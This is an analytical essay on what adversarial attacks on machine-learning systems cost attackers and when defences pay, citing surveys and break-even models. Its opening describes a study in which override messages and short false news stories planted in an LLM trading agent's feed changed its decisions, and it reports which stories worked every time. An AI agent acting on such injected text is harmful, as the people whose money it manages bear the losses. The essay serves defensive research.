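This study compared a simple attack with a more technical one. Messages that tried to override the agent's instructions changed 14 per cent of its decisions, or 16 per cent excluding a type of message that could not work on this agent. Plain false news changed 62 per cent. Two false stories of about 30 words each worked every time for all 15 companies. One was about the arrest of a chief executive, and the other was about a finance chief who resigned after admitting to inflated revenue. The researchers wrote them once, without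 testing them on the agent first.

Most of these tests used GPT-4o-mini, an old and cheap model. The more capable GPT-5 still changed its decision in 45 per cent of cases under five of the strongest attacks. In a team of agents, the attack success rate fell from 75 to 9 per cent when several analysts reported to one agent that compared their conclusions.

Wang and Saxena put the cost of writing a false story with a language model at less than $0.01. Their preparation took much more effort, since they surveyed about 130 kinds of event that move share prices and wrote 62 templates. An attacker could skip most of that work by copying the two best stories, but would have to name the target company each time, because a story about one company changed decisions about another only 7 per cent of the time.

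The price also leaves out the cost of reaching the agents. The researchers put each story directly into the agent's news feed, but a real attacker has to get the story there. An attacker can verify a new account on X for about 10 cents, but that won't help if no agent's feed includes the account. In 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account, which was much harder to get than a new one, and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. The report wiped an estimated $136 billion off American shares within three minutes.

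In a simulation with past share prices, a false story made an agent with $20,000 to spend trade about $16,000 worth of shares in the direction the attacker wanted. Wang and Saxena estimate that someone who traded ahead of the agent could make roughly $10 per agent. That is about right if each dollar traded moves the price by one part in ten million. A $16,000 order then moves the price by 0.16 per cent, or 0.08 per cent on average while the order goes through, and 0.08 per cent of $16,000 is about $13. This price movement assumes a thinly traded share, but the companies in the simulation were larger, so their prices would move less.

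At $10 per agent, an attacker would earn $100 from ten agents and $10,000 from 1,000, but nobody knows how many agents read the same feed. The attacker would also need capital, a brokerage account and a willingness to risk prosecution for market manipulation. The researchers assume an attacker who can only post messages and so would earn nothing from the trades.

The victims' losses are no guide to the attacker's profit either. In the two-month simulation, repeated false good news left accounts that started with $10,000 an average of $1,309 better off than they would otherwise have been. The attacker controlled what the agents bought but not how prices moved, and much of the gain came from one share that rose.

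### What a low price proves

Lack of money can't explain the absence of a cheap attack. An attacker who can pay for repacked malware can also pay $60 for expired domains. Whether he should depends on the chance of success and the gain, which most of these experiments did not try to measure in money. If the domains and a week of labour cost $2,060, and the poisoned images have a one in ten chance of causing a useful error, that error must be worth more than $20,600 to him for the attack to be profitable on average.

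The price of an attack is most informative when criminals already earn money from the result. People who send malicious attachments can use any method that gets them past Gmail, so a cheap and reliable one could have found buyers quickly. No such market existed for the last layer of a language model, and the $20 price of extracting it was no reason to expect one.

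## What the cost argument implies for research and defence

### What researchers test and what companies expose

If cost decides which attacks criminals use, security research should report the cost of attacks and test the kinds of detector that criminals face. Apruzzese and colleagues checked for this in the 88 papers on attacks and defences published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. They found no mention of cost in 27 per cent of the papers. They also found that 63 per cent used images as test data, while only 20 per cent tested a real system and only 5 per cent covered malware, phishing or network intrusion.

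Apruzzese and colleagues point out that this doesn't make any single paper wrong. An experiment on photographs can show how a type of model fails. But a security team that reads all 88 papers will learn little about which attacks to expect on its own product. The count ends in 2021, so it leaves out later research on language models.

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, reviewed newer papers, published since 2022, on detectors that watch network traffic for break-ins. They concluded that most attacks on these detectors still need something an outsider rarely has, such as the detector's verdicts or a list of the traffic features it uses.

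Companies have given attacks on machine learning little attention. Kumar and colleagues asked 28 companies about them in 2020. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, most did not know how to respond, and the companies worried mainly about poisoning. Raff and colleagues report that only six were ready to assign staff to making their models more robust. This lack of interest fits the cheapest-path claim but is poor evidence for it, because people who have never thought about an attack cannot have judged it too expensive.

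Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI what access outsiders had to their systems. A third let outsiders send queries and see the answers, and a quarter gave no access. Only 4 per cent gave outsiders both the model and the ability to send it inputs, which an attacker needs to compute gradients directly. They also compared the number of queries that companies allow with the number that published attacks need.

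| Queries | Evasion papers needing this many | Model extraction papers needing this many | Practitioners allowing this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | – | 15.6% |
| No answer | – | – | 19.1% |

Most of the evasion papers describe attacks that need 100 to 1,000 queries. Few companies set their limit in that range, but an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a company that allows a million. Between 24 and 29 per cent of the practitioners allow enough queries for a 500-query attack. An attack that needed only 50 queries could reach up to 44 per cent, while cutting an attack from 50,000 queries to 5,000 would add at most 7 percentage points. Researchers who want to show that more companies are at risk should therefore try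 to design attacks that need fewer than 100 queries.

The gap is wider for poisoning. Of 16 poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues considered, 13 described attacks that altered between 10 and 30 per cent of the training data, and the other three described attacks that altered more. Yet 72 per cent of the practitioners said that outsiders could not reach their training data. Of this group, 17 per cent took more than half their data from public sources, so some of them are less safe than their answer suggests. Nearly half of all the practitioners also adapted models trained by somebody else, which could already be poisoned. The attack on expired web domains, which needs to alter only 0.01 per cent of a dataset, fits these conditions much better than the usual experiment does.

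The survey records the access that companies think they give, which may be less than criminals can get. An antivirus company might truthfully answer that it limits queries, while criminals test its product through a private scanning service. Grosse and colleagues also recruited through social media and personal contacts, and only 14 per cent of the participants' companies were in cybersecurity. The survey's percentages therefore describe AI in business generally and may not hold for detectors.

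### From likelihood to a decision

Apruzzese and colleagues propose a procedure for deciding which attacks to defend against. The defender first estimates how likely an attack is by weighing its cost to the attacker against the attacker's potential gain. The defender then combines this likelihood with the damage to the victim to estimate the risk, and compares the risk with the cost of a countermeasure, including the work of building and maintaining it.

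Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's customers lose $500,000 a year to phishing pages with blurred logos. A defence that halves this loss would save $250,000 a year and cost $100,000, so it is worth buying. Suppose also that an attack with a surrogate model would cost the customers $1 million, but has only a 5 per cent chance of happening in any year. A defence that prevents 80 per cent of that damage would save an average of $40,000 a year and cost $200,000, so the company should leave it for now.

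The procedure is sensible, but someone has to estimate the 5 per cent. A cheap and lucrative attack is more likely than an expensive and unrewarding one, but no formula converts costs and gains into a probability. The company can avoid some of the guesswork by calculating the likelihood at which its decision would change. Here that is 25 per cent, so people who disagree about whether the true figure is 2 or 10 per cent can still agree not to buy the defence.

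The procedure also treats the attacker's gain and the victim's damage separately, because they can be very different. When a company refuses to pay a ransom, the criminals get nothing, but the company still has to rebuild its systems. The maker of the detector that failed may lose nothing if its contract excludes liability or an insurer covers the claim. It may even earn money by helping with the recovery. A maker that counts only its own losses will therefore spend less on defence than its customers would want, although the risk of losing those customers gives it some reason to spend more.

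### How to test an attack or a defence

A researcher with a new attack should try simple ones first. If blurring a logo gets 30 per cent of pages past a detector and a gradient-based method gets 35 per cent past it, the new method adds 5 percentage points. Apruzzese and colleagues warn against studying an attacker who knows almost nothing but uses a very sophisticated method, since such an attacker may have a simpler way to get the same result. They praise a study that began with attackers who did not know the detector existed and gradually gave them more knowledge. The weakest attackers failed, and publishing such failures is useful because they show which defences already work against the most likely attackers.

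Papers should also report labour and expertise. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest estimating the time it took to write the attack's code, which researchers can partly reconstruct from the code's dated change history. They admit this measure is imperfect, and it misses the weeks someone may spend thinking before writing anything. A log of hours would be better. Reporting the hours spent by the attack's inventors would help predict who will attack first. It would also help to report how long a competent programmer takes to repeat the attack from the published code, since that affects how many others will follow.

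If a paper also counts flagged and ordinary queries separately, readers can weigh each kind by its consequences. A flagged query has much more serious consequences for an attacker at a bank than on a private antivirus scanner.

The value of a defence is the profit the attacker loses after switching to his next best option. The phisher with 1,000 pages in the earlier example could earn $4,900 from simple edits, $2,800 by text message or $1,000 from a surrogate model. Blocking the simple edits reduces his profit by $2,100, because he moves to text messages. Blocking only the surrogate attack does not reduce his profit, however well the defence performs in an experiment, because he was not going to use that attack.

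These comparisons require data from detectors in use, which most researchers cannot get. Apruzzese and colleagues ask companies to publish outlines of how their systems work and to set clear rules for researchers who want to test them. They also ask anyone who studies private data to release the attacks found in it, or at least to describe them in enough detail for others to reproduce them. Companies have a reason to refuse, since criminals can read the same material. A company could reduce that risk by releasing attacks only after it has learned to block them.

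### When a more robust model pays

The usual defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which the model learns from altered inputs with their correct labels. This makes the model more robust, but it tends to make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues work out when this trade-off is worthwhile. Let A be the accuracy of the normal model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of all inputs that are attacks on the model.

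They assume that every attack fools the normal model, so its error rate is

(1 − p)(1 − A) + p.

They also assume that the robust model does no worse on attacks than on anything else, so its error rate is

1 − A + z.

If all errors cost the same, the robust model is better when its error rate is lower. Subtracting one expression from the other reduces this condition to

Ap > z.

With an accuracy of 95 per cent and a loss of 3 percentage points, p, the share of inputs that are attacks, must exceed 0.03/0.95, or about 3.2 per cent, for the robust model to be the better choice. If fewer than one input in 32 is an attack, the robust model's extra mistakes on ordinary inputs outweigh the attacks it stops.

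Training costs raise the threshold further. Raff and colleagues estimate that training a robust model takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as training a normal one. Suppose that training the normal model costs $100, each error costs $1, and 5 per cent of inputs are attacks. The robust model then saves 1.75 cents per input, or $17,500 over a million inputs. That is enough to cover its training at 100 times the normal cost ($10,000), but not at 1,000 times ($100,000).

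Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021) give an example with a much higher threshold in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*. Using published results for a model that sorts small photographs into ten categories, they find that adversarial training is worthwhile only if at least 17 per cent of the inputs are adversarial examples.

The two thresholds are compatible. Let g be the improvement in accuracy on attacked inputs. With equal error costs, the robust model is better when

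pg > (1 − p)z.

Raff and colleagues' assumptions make g equal to A − z, which is 92 percentage points in the example above. In the photograph example, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent, so z was 7.9 points. The threshold of 17 per cent implies a g of only about 39 points, which is lower than they assume because the trained model still misclassified many of the attacked images. With the complete protection they assume, the threshold would have been 8.3 per cent. Their rule therefore overstates the benefit of robust models, and a company that uses it should substitute a measured value of g.

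The assumption that all errors cost the same is a bigger weakness, as Raff and colleagues point out. If a bank approves a loan by mistake, an honest customer may return the money or a court may recover it, but a fraudster will have moved it abroad. If an error on an attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the left side of the condition becomes kpg, and the threshold falls by a factor of roughly k.

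| Cost of an error on an attack | Threshold with z = 3 points and g = 92 points | Threshold with z = 7.9 points and g = 39 points |
|---|---|---|
| Same as an ordinary error | 3.2% | 17% |
| 10 times as much | 0.33% | 2.0% |
| 100 times as much | 0.03% | 0.20% |

The log of the commercial phishing detector gives a rough estimate of p for a real product. It may have held about 200 possible adversarial examples among at least 200,000 pages, so p is at most 0.1 per cent. At that rate, a robust model with the better figures in the table would be worth using only if missing an adversarial page cost at least 33 times as much as an ordinary error. This is possible, since a phishing victim can lose a lot of money, while a wrongly blocked page may be only a nuisance.

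This estimate could be too low because it leaves out pages that the detector confidently passed. It could also be too high a value for p, which should count only attacks that the robust model would stop. A model trained to ignore tiny changes to pixels may still misclassify a page with no logo, and most of the phishers' tricks were of that cruder kind.

Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of inputs by hand, which would also catch attacks that raised no alert. If a company checks 1,000 inputs and finds 10 attacks, the true share of attacks is probably between 0.5 and 1.8 per cent. With the better figures in the table, it should keep its normal model if all errors cost the same, but switch to the robust one if an error on an attack costs ten times as much. If only 0.1 per cent of inputs were attacks, a sample of that size would contain about one, so the company would have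 to check many thousands of inputs to get a useful estimate.

### Cheaper ways to defend a model

A company may not need a robust model even if attacks on it are common. Raff and colleagues suggest making customers register with a credit card before they can send queries, which makes each lost account expensive for the attacker. To prevent poisoning, a company can digitally sign each training example and its label so that any later change is detectable, but this does not help if the example was already poisoned when it was collected. Retraining a model regularly can also make an attack prepared on the old version less effective.

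elShehaby and Matrawy tested retraining on network intrusion detectors and found that it could weaken gradient-based attacks even when the new training data contained no adversarial examples. A company has to retrain such a detector anyway, because normal traffic changes, so this protection is almost free. They also doubt that an attacker who could query the detector freely would need gradients, since he could simply try changes until one worked. Cheap trial and error weakens the case for gradients, but does nothing to make the detector safer.

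In a second paper from the same year, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) argue that most defences against gradient-based attacks on intrusion detectors are expensive and bring little return, and propose using a simpler model instead. After testing about 2,200 configurations, they chose a neural network with a single hidden layer and 30 traffic features. Attackers allowed to make the largest changes fooled this network less than 30 per cent of the time, but fooled much deeper networks more than half the time, even when those deeper networks had been adversarially trained. The simple network was also more than 99.9 per cent accurate on unaltered traffic and trained in about eight seconds.

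The result is a good reason to try a small model before a large one. It is weaker evidence against adversarial training, because the adversarially trained networks were also deeper and used all 123 features. A fairer comparison would use adversarial training on the small network too. The argument about low return also applies to the small network's robustness. If criminals never use gradient-based attacks against intrusion detectors, resisting those attacks has no practical benefit, and the network's real advantages are speed and simplicity.

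elShehaby and Matrawy also attribute part of the simple network's resistance to gradient masking, meaning that the gradient is often zero and gives the attacker no direction to follow. This kind of protection has a poor record. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, recount how Athalye and colleagues found that most published defences against evasion worked by hiding the gradient, and that an attacker could get around this with little effort. The simple network may therefore be less robust than the tests suggest.

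### The dispute over worst-case tests

After that discovery, researchers began to expect every new defence to survive an attacker who knows exactly how it works and can query it as often as they like. Athalye and colleagues thought it meaningless to set an artificial limit on the attacker's computing power, such as a few thousand steps. A few thousand more steps on a rented computer may cost less than a dollar, which supports their view.

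Eykholt and colleagues think this standard has held back practical defences, because a new defence has to be nearly perfect while reviewers accept attacks that rest on generous assumptions. Their example is an attack on software that looks for hospital staff who open patients' records without good reason. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who is assumed to have the software's model and to know all or a large part of the hospital's access log. He makes extra requests so that the one he wants to hide looks normal. When he knows the whole log, the software misses 77 per cent of the hidden requests and all of the extra ones. When he knows only part of it, theNumbers fall to 70 and 25 per cent. Even that part contains nearly 25,000 requests a week, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140 from his own work.

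They add that anyone with such access could probably bypass the software altogether, which would be a more urgent problem for the hospital than an attack on the model. They also object that worst-case tests ignore everything a defender can do before the attack is ready. An attacker usually has to study the model first by sending it many unusual queries, and Eykholt and colleagues found that simple monitoring could detect this and stop existing attacks before they began. Yet all 31 evasion defences in a widely used software library filter inputs or improve the model, and none detects an attacker's preparation.

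Much of the disagreement disappears if researchers treat a worst-case test as measuring a limit, not forecasting what attackers will do. An engineer may load a bridge until it breaks without expecting anyone to drive that much weight across it. A defence that survives an attacker who knows everything will also survive one who knows less, and it will not fail if somebody publishes the model. Google had published the file-type model that Gmail used, so an attacker could learn everything about it for free. But if a defence fails the test, the result does not show how much a real attacker would have to spend to defeat it.

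Apruzzese and colleagues accept this division. They write that researchers can properly study attackers with perfect knowledge who can break any system, but that testing is expensive and companies can reasonably deal with common threats first. A reviewer of their paper wanted them to distinguish between designing a defence for attackers who can only send queries, which is reasonable, and relying on a defence that works only because it is secret, which is not. Apruzzese and colleagues agreed, and asked only that reviewers stop rejecting papers simply because the attacker lacks perfect knowledge.

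The reviewer's distinction can be expressed as a cost. Suppose a defence stops 90 per cent of attacks until somebody spends $50,000 working out how it works, and hardly any after that. A criminal acting alone would need a very profitable target to justify spending that much. Someone renting out an attack tool to 1,000 customers could recover the money by charging each of them $50, so the defence would probably not last long against a widely rented tool. A secret key that the company can replace is much better, because the attacker has to pay again after every change. Papers on defences could report both the result of a worst-case test and how much an attacker would have to spend to get the knowledge that the test assumes.

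### Attack rates that depend on the defence

A break-even rule needs an attack rate, and the rate a company observes partly reflects the defences it already has. A shop that has never had a burglary should not conclude that it can remove its locks. Samsinger and colleagues deal with this by treating the attacker as a player in a game, who attacks only when it pays. For each input, he earns

R₊s − R₋(1 − s) − O,

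where s is his chance of success, R₊ his gain from success, R₋ his loss from failure and O the cost of making the attempt.

Suppose an attacker gains $2 from success, loses $1 from failure and pays $1 per attempt. If he succeeds 90 per cent of the time against the normal model, he earns an average of 70 cents per attempt. If adversarial training cuts his success rate to 51 per cent, he loses an average of 47 cents per attempt, so he stops. The company now sees no attacks and has a less accurate model, so it is tempted to switch back to the normal model, but the attacks return if it does.

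Neither choice is stable, so both sides mix their strategies. With the accuracy figures from the photograph example, attacks settle at 17 per cent of inputs, the rate at which the company does equally well with either model. The company uses the robust model about 60 per cent of the time, just enough to make attacking unprofitable on average. Real companies don't choose their models at random, but if some use robust models and others don't, the effect is much the same for a criminal who can't tell them apart.

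This happens only if attackers control more than 17 per cent of the inputs. If they control less, the company does better with the normal model even when they attack as much as they can. Samsinger and colleagues therefore conclude that the largest share of inputs attackers could alter may matter more than anything else in practice. A company can sometimes estimate that share from its business. A detector inside a factory may receive almost all its data from the owner's machines, while a spam filter receives a lot from strangers.

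A defence can also take years to develop, while the cost of an attack can collapse as soon as somebody releases a convenient tool. Suppose a surrogate attack costs $10,000 today, the price halves every year, and criminals will start using it at $2,500, which it will reach in two years. If a good defence takes four years to develop, a company that starts now will be exposed for two years, and one that waits for the first attack will be exposed for four. The decision to begin research should therefore depend on what an attack is likely to cost when the defence is ready.

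A company can put off deploying a robust model for longer than it can put off the research, because the model reduces accuracy for as long as it is in use. The company could develop the model, keep it in reserve, and switch to it when random checks show that attacks have passed the break-even rate. This plan works only if the first attacks do limited damage and the company notices them.

A rare attack can also matter more than all the common ones together. If a bank suffers 1,000 small frauds a year at $100 each, it loses $100,000. If it also has a 2 per cent chance each year of losing $20 million to a single attack on its fraud detector, the average loss from that attack is $400,000 a year. Ranking attacks by frequency would put the small frauds first. A bank that could not survive a $20 million loss should be willing to pay more than $400,000 a year to avoid it.

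Even then, the bank could have a person check every payment above a certain size instead of making its model robust. If there are 50 such payments a day and each check costs $10, the bank spends $182,500 a year, which is worthwhile if the checks prevent at least 46 per cent of the expected loss from the large attack. The checks would also catch a thief who had bribed an employee or stolen a password, which a more robust model would not.
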